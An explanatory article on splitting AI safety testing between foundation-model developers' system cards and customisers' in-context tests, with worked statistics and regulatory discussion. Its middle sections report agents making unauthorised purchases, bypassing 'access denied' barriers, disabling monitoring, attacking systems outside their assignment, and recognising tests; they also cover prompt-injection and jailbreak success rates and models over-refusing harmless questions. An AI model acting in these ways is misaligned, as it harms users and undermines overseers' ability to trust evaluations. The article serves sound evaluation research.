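# Testing foundation models twice: developers' system cards and customisers' tests in context

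## What is bifurcated testing, and who tests what?

Bifurcated testing is a proposed division of labour in checking AI systems for errors and harmful behaviour. The company that builds a general AI model tests that model, and each company that adapts it for a particular job tests the adapted version under the conditions of that job. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg set out the idea in *The regulation of fine-tuning* in December 2025. Hacker is a professor of law and ethics at European University Viadrina, and Holweg is a professor of operations management at Oxford. Their article is mainly about regulation and liability in the EU and gives the testing scheme only a few paragraphs, but much of its argument about who should be responsible for a harmful output depends on someone having tested both versions.

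The scheme concerns foundation models, which their makers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples, and EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. Training a language model consists largely of having it predict missing words in an enormous quantity of text, while software keeps adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, stress that this training isn't aimed at any particular task. The maker therefore has no obvious target to test the model against. An older kind of model, built only to score loan applications, say, learns from cases with known answers, so its maker can test it on similar cases held back from training.

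### Developer, customiser, deployer

Hacker and Holweg use the case of a car insurer that wants a chatbot to assess whether applicants qualify for cover. A developer has trained and released the base model, which here means the model as released, including its safety training. (Engineers also use "base model" for the model before safety training.) A software firm, the customiser, adapts the base model to the insurer's business through instructions, documents, further training or added software. The insurer, as deployer, puts the finished chatbot on its website.

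One firm often holds more than one of these roles. An insurer with its own engineers is both customiser and deployer, and OpenAI, which trains models and also runs ChatGPT, is all three. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, observed that the same organisation often builds both models and applications. The chain can also be longer. Wang and colleagues list data suppliers, computing providers and hosting services, and they distinguish customisers who fine-tune a model ("adapters") from those who build it into other software ("integrators").

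Testing is awkward because developers and customisers can work without knowing much about each other. Wang and colleagues point out that a customiser can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer need not know how or for what purpose anyone will fine-tune it.

### The ladder of customisation

Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of adapting a model by how far the customiser intervenes, from writing a careful prompt to training a new model. The insurer could use any of them.

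| Step | What the insurer might do | The base model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Tell the model to summarise each claim letter in three sentences | Stay the same |
| Settings | Turn down the randomness, so that repeated questions get similar answers | Stay the same |
| Retrieval of documents | Connect the model to the current policy booklets | Stay the same |
| Custom assistant | Package standing instructions and the booklets as a claims helper for staff | Stay the same |
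| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on ten years of past decisions about applicants | Change |
| Distillation | Train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the large one | Stay the same; the small model has weights of its own |

The main setting is temperature, T. A language model assigns a score z_i to each candidate i for the next word, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T). Almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring word when T is low, and the software picks unlikely words more often as T rises.

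In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. This can completely change the answers without changing the model's weights. In one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a factory uses such a system for maintenance advice, and workers come to harm because the documents are out of date. Hacker and Holweg note that a test that treated the documents as correct would miss the error. A custom assistant combines retrieval with elaborate standing instructions, usually through a tool the developer supplies, such as OpenAI's builder for custom GPTs.

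Fine-tuning is further training, and it takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the customiser supplies examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, people or another model rank outputs, and training shifts the weights towards producing the kind that ranked higher. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train fewer weights, freezes an original block of weights W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the system computes with W + BA. The developer's original file doesn't change, but the model that answers customers uses the added matrices as well as the original weights.

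Distillation is an odd fit as the highest level of customisation, because it leaves the large "teacher" model unchanged and produces a separate "student" model. Hacker and Holweg generally regard the student as a new model. A student that closely resembles its teacher may still differ in how often its output contains invented facts or how sensitive it is to wording.

The ranking measures the degree of intervention, which is a poor guide to danger. Hacker and Holweg themselves warn that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. They also expect more risk from retrieval over a nuclear regulator's files than from fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data. The ranking also has no level for connecting a model to tools, such as those for sending e-mail or running code, although their description of the customiser's test does include risks from integrating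 the model into a firm's workflow.

### Model cards and system cards

The developer's half of the scheme relies on a kind of document that developers already publish, which descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that machine learning had no standard way to communicate how a trained model performs. Existing documentation told users very little about intended uses, likely pitfalls or differences in performance between groups of people. They proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany each released model. Its nine sections, listed in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the factors that affect its performance, the metrics, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and advice for users.

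Mitchell and colleagues drew up two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic language. Each model did one task, so its maker could fill in "intended use" and choose test data to match. That section is far harder to write for a foundation model. Even for ordinary models, practice has fallen short of the proposal. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of many model cards by Liang and colleagues. The cards varied a good deal in quality, and the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a customiser would most want to read, were often missing or incomplete.

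A system card covers a model's safeguards as well as the model itself. OpenAI wrote an early one for DALL·E 2, an image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the company first previewed it to a limited number of trusted users and opened it as a beta in July 2022. System cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4 with vision followed, and OpenAI drew on the adversarial testing behind all three when it tested DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), dated 3 October, covers the work of outside red teamers (testers who try to provoke bad outputs), evaluations of the main risks, and the measures OpenAI took against them. In a footnote, OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as its inspiration. It also listed protections outside the image model, including ChatGPT's refusal to write prompts for certain images and classifiers that screen incoming prompts. OpenAI still used the format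 in 2026, when its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* described a "safety stack" along with the model.

In these cases OpenAI was developer, customiser and deployer at once, and its system cards describe both the finished product and the model inside it. Hacker and Holweg use "system card" more narrowly, to mean a developer's report on how the base model performs in general use and what its known risks are.

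### The two tests

Hacker and Holweg's premise is that every output of a customised model is a joint product of developer and customiser. They reason that a model's behaviour depends on its architecture and settings, its training, and its inputs and context of use. The developer decides most of the architecture, settings and training, while the customiser and the users supply the inputs, which can matter a great deal. As examples, they mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour deteriorated rapidly under the influence of its users, and experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which redundant wording in a question significantly degraded the answers. On their account, the more a customiser changes, the larger its part in the result.

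As a statement about causes the premise is hard to dispute, since no output occurs without both a model and a prompt. It does not yet tell anyone who should test what. For that, Hacker and Holweg assign two tests:

- The developer tests the base model in a generic environment, that is, under standard conditions tied to no particular customer, with standardised benchmarks and metrics. It publishes the results in the system card.
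- The customiser tests the adapted model in the specific context for which it is intended, with metrics chosen for that context. This test covers behaviour under real-world conditions and any risks that come from prompts, fine-tuning or integration with other software.

For the insurer's chatbot, the developer might run published benchmarks for social bias on the base model. The customiser would test the finished chatbot with realistic applications and check whether applicants who differ only in, say, ethnic origin receive different answers. The developer's results go into a public document. For the customiser, Hacker and Holweg recommend internal records and a voluntary register of the main features of modified models, neither of which would necessarily show outsiders the customiser's test results.

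Testing is divided mainly because developers and customisers can foresee different things. The same model may write a humorous birthday poem for one user and give mental-health advice to another, and the second use calls for much stricter scrutiny. A developer cannot test every customised version in context, because it often does not know that the customisation exists. Cost is another reason. In a passage on models that write code, Hacker and Holweg appeal to the "least-cost avoider" principle from the economics of law, under which a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A flaw in the base model reaches every product built on it, so the developer should look for it instead of a thousand customisers each looking separately. Under the same principle, the customiser should run the test in context, because it already has the applicants, the documents and the past decisions.

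They derive a rule of attribution from this division. Under this rule, if the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, the customisation caused it and the customiser is responsible. If the unmodified model does produce it, the developer is responsible, and if both contributed, both may be liable. To apply the rule, testers need a reference version, a preserved copy of the unmodified base model, so that they can run the same tests on it and on the customised model.

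Hacker and Holweg claim that only such a dual regime can ensure "comprehensive coverage". This is a strong claim to make without data. They reason from how models work and from legal principle, and they did not try the scheme on a real product. Wang and colleagues make a good case for half of it, the customiser's test. They argue that testing a foundation model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because such harms arise from the combination of model and application. They are much less hopeful about tracing responsibility afterwards. Product liability law can deal with a faulty component because the component stays distinct from the larger product, but a model that someone has fine-tuned or built into an application, they write, "cannot be cleanly disaggregated back into its original components". Hacker and Holweg's test does not require separating the components, because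 it compares the whole modified model with a stored copy of the original. However, they do not settle whether the difference between the two identifies a cause.

### An earlier division, by layer

Two years before, Weidinger and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, had divided safety testing differently. They drew on safety engineering, where specialists in complex systems had stopped assuming that a system is safe once each part has passed its own test. Their scheme has three layers, which can be illustrated with misinformation. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people who use a particular application believe those statements, which may depend on who they are and how clearly the application labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, researchers study how widespread use of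 such systems affects public knowledge and trust in the media.

These layers classify tests by what is tested, whereas Hacker and Holweg classify them by who has to do the testing, so a customiser's tests can fall in more than one layer. Under the bifurcated scheme, a customiser that fine-tunes a model is responsible both for measuring its error rate on insurance questions, which belongs to the capability layer, and for studying how applicants react to the chatbot's answers, which belongs to the human interaction layer. Weidinger and colleagues consider developers best placed to test capability, builders of applications to test human interaction, and governments and other third parties to test systemic impact. They treat these as primary responsibilities that overlap. Builders of applications, for instance, should also test the capabilities of the parts they modify, and their usage data puts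 them in a good position to study wider effects.

Their survey of the tests available in October 2023 found most of them at the capability layer, with few on human interaction or systemic impact. If that pattern still holds, a developer can use existing tests for much of its half of the work, while a customiser has to devise many of its own. No one is clearly responsible for testing systemic impact under Hacker and Holweg's two tests. A developer running benchmarks in a generic environment will not observe it, and an insurer testing one chatbot sees only its own applicants.

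## What does a developer's system card show about a product built on the model?

A developer runs the tests in its system card under settings that a customiser's product may not share, so the customiser needs to know the settings as well as the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, is useful to check because it is long and OpenAI has corrected it several times. GPT-6 Astra is a language model that can also work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by browsing the web, running code or operating other software. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November.

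### Two measurements from start to finish

HealthBench Professional is a public test of how capably and safely a model handles the kind of work clinicians might give it. Astra scored 64.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The scoring starts from a rubric, a list of criteria, and an answer earns points for the good things it contains. Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers earned 68.2 points before this adjustment and averaged 3,185 characters, which gives

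68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 60.5 by the same calculation. The figures for Astra date from 22 September, when OpenAI replaced the original ones because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI didn't explain the misconfiguration in its change log. A customiser who chose Astra in the first half of September would have relied on the faulty scores.

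The other measurement tested Astra as an agent in realistic software for e-mail, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI gave it tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, all of which could be completed safely. OpenAI measured how often the agent caused harm that nobody had asked for, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. It ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions on when the agent must ask the user for approval, which is the default for users. Astra's rate of these misaligned outcomes was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 18.8% to 8.0%.

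| What a customiser would ask | HealthBench Professional | Workplace tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | GPT-6 Astra; no build or reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra; no build or reasoning setting |
| What system prompt? | Not given, except that it does not mention the length penalty | With and without the confirmation policy; no full text of either prompt |
| What tools? | Not given | Kinds of software, but no list of applications |
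| Safeguards outside the model? | Not given | Not given, apart from the policy |
| How many cases and runs? | Not given | Not given |
| How did OpenAI score it? | Rubric points, adjusted for length | Share of misaligned outcomes; no account of who or what judged them |
| Result | 64.7 | 3.4% without the policy, 3.0% with it |

A customiser can fill some of the gaps for HealthBench Professional from the benchmark's publication, but OpenAI points to no such source for the workplace tasks.

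Without the number of runs, readers can't interpret small differences. Suppose OpenAI ran Astra 1,000 times in each condition and the runs were independent. The standard error of the difference between 3.4% and 3.0% would be √[(0.034 × 0.966 + 0.030 × 0.970) / 1,000], or about 0.8 percentage points, which is twice the difference. A gap that small would need roughly 15,000 runs per condition to reach significance at the usual 5% level, although running the same tasks in both conditions could reduce the number. GPT-5.6 Sol's much larger drop would need fewer than 100 runs per condition. So the policy very probably helps Sol, but an outsider can't tell whether it helps Astra.

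Without the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, double its overall rate of 3.4%. Since the overall rate includes these transactions, OpenAI must have calculated the 6.8% from a smaller number of tasks, presumably those in which a transaction was possible. It doesn't give the number of tasks behind either rate. The 6.8% is more relevant than the 3.4% to a firm whose agent handles payments, but the firm can't tell how reliable it is.

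The wording of the policy is probably the most useful thing missing. The results for Sol suggest that instructions alone can more than halve the rate of harm, and a customiser who writes its own instructions won't know whether its product is closer to one condition or the other. (How far such changes move the developer's results is the subject of the next section.)

Safeguards also vary from test to test within the card. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get round the model's refusals, on the model without its production safeguards. Gray Swan, which makes tools for attacking AI systems in tests, received a version with safeguards enabled. It tried 1,810 prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An estimated 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic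 also mixes conditions and, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, tested that model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

Testing the bare model makes sense because filters could hide what it would do by itself. But customers usually buy the model with filters, which can change which model answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 answers if it is biology. A customiser who built a biology assistant on Fable would therefore need the results for Opus 5 as well.

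### What only the developer can test well

Some failures are too rare for a customiser to find. OpenAI looked for them by replaying its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. It took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new ending while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at the two highest levels of severity (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). A customiser who ran 200 test cases on a system with Astra's rate would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one such event.

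The simulated endings were not fully realistic. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real ending from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI also treats the result mainly as evidence about its own internal use, since customers' tasks differ from those of its staff. Still, few customisers have tens of thousands of recorded tasks to replay.

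Tests for severe hazards need specialists, and sometimes a version of the model that customers never receive. To test how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which is less likely to refuse and so better shows the underlying ability. For Mythos 5.2, it had experts attempt difficult scientific projects with the model's help. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report from the exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. The blogger agrees, but complains that readers need to know what higher number would have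 changed the decision. A customiser likewise can read the conclusion but not check it.

Outside testers can do some of this work if the developer gives them early access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. On two of those days it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. However, the version that outside testers see early may not be the one on sale. METR, another evaluator, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and according to thezvi, that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

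A developer can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5 during reckless or destructive actions and concluded that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". A customer who reaches the model only through an API, which returns just the model's outputs, cannot repeat that analysis.

A developer can run several models through the same test, so the comparisons in a system card are generally more useful than the absolute scores. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, partway through an office task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That difference is useful to a customiser choosing between the two models, even if neither rate would be the same in its own product.

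However, these comparisons can favour the new model, because OpenAI built many of its tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI acknowledges that older models can be expected to score low on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because attackers designed those prompts to defeat them. A model that was no safer overall but failed on different prompts would also score better on such a set. A customiser also can't safely compare scores across cards, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data change over time, and other developers use their own tests.

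### From a score to a claim about one use

Getting from a score to a conclusion about a product takes several inferences. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to examine them one at a time. He calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones "projectible" when the evidence warrants it. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue" to show how evidence can fit two incompatible rules. An emerald is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the rules give different colours for emeralds first examined later. Similarly, a high score on legal questions that come with all the materials supplied fits both "this model is good at legal reasoning" and "this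 model is good at legal questions that come with all the materials supplied", and more questions of the same sort won't show which is true.

A benchmark may also fail to measure the ability it is named after. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A poorly chosen task can mix two abilities. For example, a model can lose points for formatting on a reasoning test that requires an awkward answer format. The review covers published research benchmarks, so its findings don't directly apply to the private tests in a system card, which are harder to assess because outsiders often can't see the questions.

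Reynolds uses five fields to describe both what was tested and what is inferred from it: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A pharmacy chain might cite Astra's HealthBench Professional score to support an advice service for customers that it wants to build on the model. The object then changes from Astra to Astra with the chain's instructions and leaflets. The population changes from clinicians' cases to customers' questions, and the conditions change from OpenAI's test set-up to a phone app. The outcome changes from rubric points to whether a customer takes the right medicine, and the period changes from September 2026 to whenever the app is in use. The chain would need evidence covering each change, or a good reason to think the change is harmless.

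His own example is a group of employment lawyers in Ontario who want to use a model to draft research memos. The developer reports a high score on legal questions. The tool will search the firm's database, and a lawyer will check each memo. He finds seven links between the score and the decision to use the tool.

| From | To | Evidence that would support the link |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the developer scored | More questions of the same kind | Whole families of questions held back from development; checks that the model had not met them in training |
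| Benchmark questions | Draft memos on the firm's own requests | A sample of real requests, with drafts scored against lists of authorities that lawyers prepared independently |
| Draft memos | Final memos after a lawyer's review | Scores for the same memos before and after review |
| Ordinary search results | Results that include similar but irrelevant cases | Tests with such cases inserted, kept out of earlier tuning |
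| Requests about termination clauses | Requests about notice periods | A separate sample for each type of request |
| The current model and database | A later version of either | Later cases, and new tests after any material change |
| Measured errors and review costs | Permission to use the tool | A comparison of the firm's options under values that it states openly |

A system card can provide evidence that a model's test results extend to more questions of the same kind. It may also contain hints about whether they extend to other conditions, for example if the developer has tested how irrelevant material affects answers. The firm building the product has to find out most of the rest itself.

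Even the average score in a card can hide changes that matter to the firm. Reynolds cites data from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant context to benchmark questions in 32 pairings of model and benchmark. The average score typically moved by less than one percentage point. Scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven, but some rose and others fell, so the changes largely cancelled out. A customiser whose users mostly ask the kind of question that got worse would see a decline that doesn't show in the average.

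Rankings of models on a test can also fail to hold in practical use. Jung and colleagues (2026), again as Reynolds reports, gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure attitudes in people. They then compared the models' ranking on the questionnaires with their ranking on matched practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

### Why two sound links need not make a sound chain

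Suppose, as in Reynolds's example, that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the materials, and that lawyers reviewing the finished tool's drafts catch 99% of invented citations. Suppose also that the tool's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, so they had nothing in the memo to alert them to a missing case. A fifth of the final memos are therefore defective, even though both findings are true. Multiplying 90% by 99% would not account for these defects, because neither figure measures how often the search misses a case.

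Vendors of legal research tools advertised that their products would not hallucinate citations because they searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

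In that example the two studies measured different things, so a careful reader could spot the gap by comparing their descriptions. A chain can also break when they match exactly. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether a defect remains after review. The chance of a final defect, given the score, is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B).

One study may estimate P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, and another may estimate P(Z | D), how often defects survive review. The formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review for systems with that score. P(Z | D) can safely replace it only if, among defective drafts, the score does not help predict whether the defect survives review.

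In a made-up example of how this can go wrong, two systems each write 100 drafts. The higher-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts, mostly with missing authorities, and reviewers catch 5. The lower-scoring one produces 40, all with invented citations, and reviewers catch every one. Reviewers have therefore caught 45 of 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts 1 defective final memo from the higher-scoring system and 4 from the other. The true numbers are 5 and 0, so anyone relying on the prediction would choose the wrong system. The error comes from averaging the catch rate, not from either study, because reviewers find some defects much more easily than others.

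Reynolds presents this as a general principle about evidence and grants that existing theories of test validity already accommodate it. His contribution is mostly a procedure for finding the gaps. If that procedure looks too demanding, a small firm can instead score a sample of its own final memos and leave the benchmark out of its argument. The developer's score then helps the firm decide which models are worth trying.

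### When people use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually direct test of what people do with a model's answers. The researchers recruited 1,298 people and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

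| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Fewer than 34.5% | Fewer than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the medical knowledge, but users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. In Reynolds's terms, the object had changed from a model to a person with a model, and the score for the model alone was of very little use in judging the pair.

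This is strong evidence that the step can fail, because random assignment rules out weaker participants having chosen to use the models. It is weaker evidence of how badly the step would fail today, because the participants were imagining an illness and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Astra's HealthBench Professional score doesn't settle that, because the benchmark covers use by clinicians and scores what the model writes, not what a patient then does.

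Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried a common substitute for human participants, simulated patients played by language models, and found that these did not predict the failures they saw with people. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Such tests are valuable because they can expose bad replies that appear only after many turns, but they may not show how real users will respond.

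### Testing the claims in a card

A customiser might instead try to disprove the card's written claims. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, did this in October with the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They examined the two cards' 56 safety claims on mental health and self-harm, violent or harmful content, and bias. An outsider could test 29 by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that outsiders couldn't repeat.

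They next looked for suitable prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests for testing whether models refuse. Its 97 prompts in the three areas covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims. A benchmark and a card can therefore share a heading such as "self-harm" even though the benchmark doesn't test every claim the card makes under it.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then reworded the prompts in seven ways and ran 1,836 variants on both models to find cases where a model refused the original but complied with the variant. Automated classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 in which the variant kept its harmful intent and the model complied. Those 19 cases contradicted 6 of the 9 covered claims for which refusal was the right measure.

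The 293 false alarms may be the most useful finding for a customiser. Anyone who had trusted the classifiers would have reported about 16 times as many failures as people could confirm. The true number of failures could still exceed 19, because the researchers checked only the cases the classifiers flagged.

The contradicted claims also need careful reading. Anthropic had reported, for example, that Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to answer questions on a bias benchmark, and that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues judged that a reply listing ethnic slurs contradicted this. The reply was plainly a failure to refuse, but it contradicts Anthropic's claim only if a remark about one benchmark is read as a promise about all outputs. Developers could prevent such disputes by stating the scope of each claim, and until they do, customisers should read the claims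 narrowly.

### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Recent models increasingly write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made such remarks more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

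More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

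Recognising a test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and watched for attacks on software projects outside the assignment. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed to flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only what it correctly takes to be fake, these results overstate the danger in real use. The Institute is still investigating this, and notes that in earlier security incidents models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before they went out of bounds.

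## How far does customisation change what the developer measured?

The developer measured a failure rate F(θ, c), where θ is the model's weights and c is everything else that affects its answers, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents and temperature. New instructions or a document search change only c, while fine-tuning changes θ and usually c as well.

Changing c can greatly change the model's answer, because the probability of each next word depends on all the text so far, including the words the model has just written. One new sentence in the instructions may make the model more likely to begin with "Sure" than with "Sorry", and the rest of the answer then depends on that opening.

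### New instructions

Instructions can make a model safer, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did for GPT-5.6 Sol, or less safe, as xAI found twice in 2025 with Grok, its chatbot, which replies to users who mention it on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to require a review of every change.

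On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model, and said the cause was independent of the model itself. For 16 hours, outdated code had instructed Grok to be blunt even if that offended people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it sounded extremist when replying to extremist posts. xAI said it had found the lines responsible through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and testing again.

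Outsiders could check only some of this. By July they could read the published prompt and its change history, and they saw xAI delete a line that had encouraged politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. xAI did not later list that line among those it blamed. Outsiders could also try the blamed lines on a Grok model through xAI's API, but they couldn't confirm that the bot on X ran the same version or see the code that assembled its full prompt. Both episodes started and ended suddenly, which fits a change of instructions better than a change of weights, but outsiders have only xAI's word that the model was not at fault.

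Examples in a prompt can also shift behaviour far outside their own subject. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with prompts that gave eight examples of reckless advice on finance or extreme sports, then asked about something else. The researchers started with 64 questions and, before looking at any results, removed every one close to finance, physical danger, medical safety or illegality. That left 35 on which a bad answer could not simply repeat what the examples taught. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.1 was a second susceptible one. Harmful examples are not enough by themselves to cause the shift, which depends partly on whether the prompt presents them as something to continue. Customisers often put sample answers in their standing instructions, so this setup is closer to normal practice than it may sound.

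### Retrieved documents

Firms usually add retrieval to make answers more accurate, but it can also make a model less safe, even when the documents are sound. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched each question. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with documents, and the rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

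Some paragraphs contained harmful information, but only 5.3% of the sets of five included one that two judge models both considered unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | All five documents safe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
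| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the two right-hand columns combine to give the overall rate:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

If a firm removed every unsafe document, the rate would fall only to about 7.9%, still about 26 times the rate without documents. A few harmful paragraphs may have counted as safe, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both judges objected. However, An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found the method effective.

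An and colleagues read unsafe answers that the model gave after being supplied with safe documents, and noticed two patterns. In some answers, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, because developers mostly train on plain questions.

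The comparison can't isolate the effect of the documents, because the model given documents was also told to answer from them. Some of the increase may come from that instruction. Customisers normally add both, so the combined effect is the relevant one for a product, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the increase.

Gemma-7B's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading. When An and colleagues asked harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, Gemma refused 22.2% of them and got only 42.5% right. It often responded, wrongly, that the documents contained nothing relevant. A model that can't find the answer to a harmless question will also fail to find the answer to a harmful one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% of the harmless questions correctly and still gave few unsafe answers.

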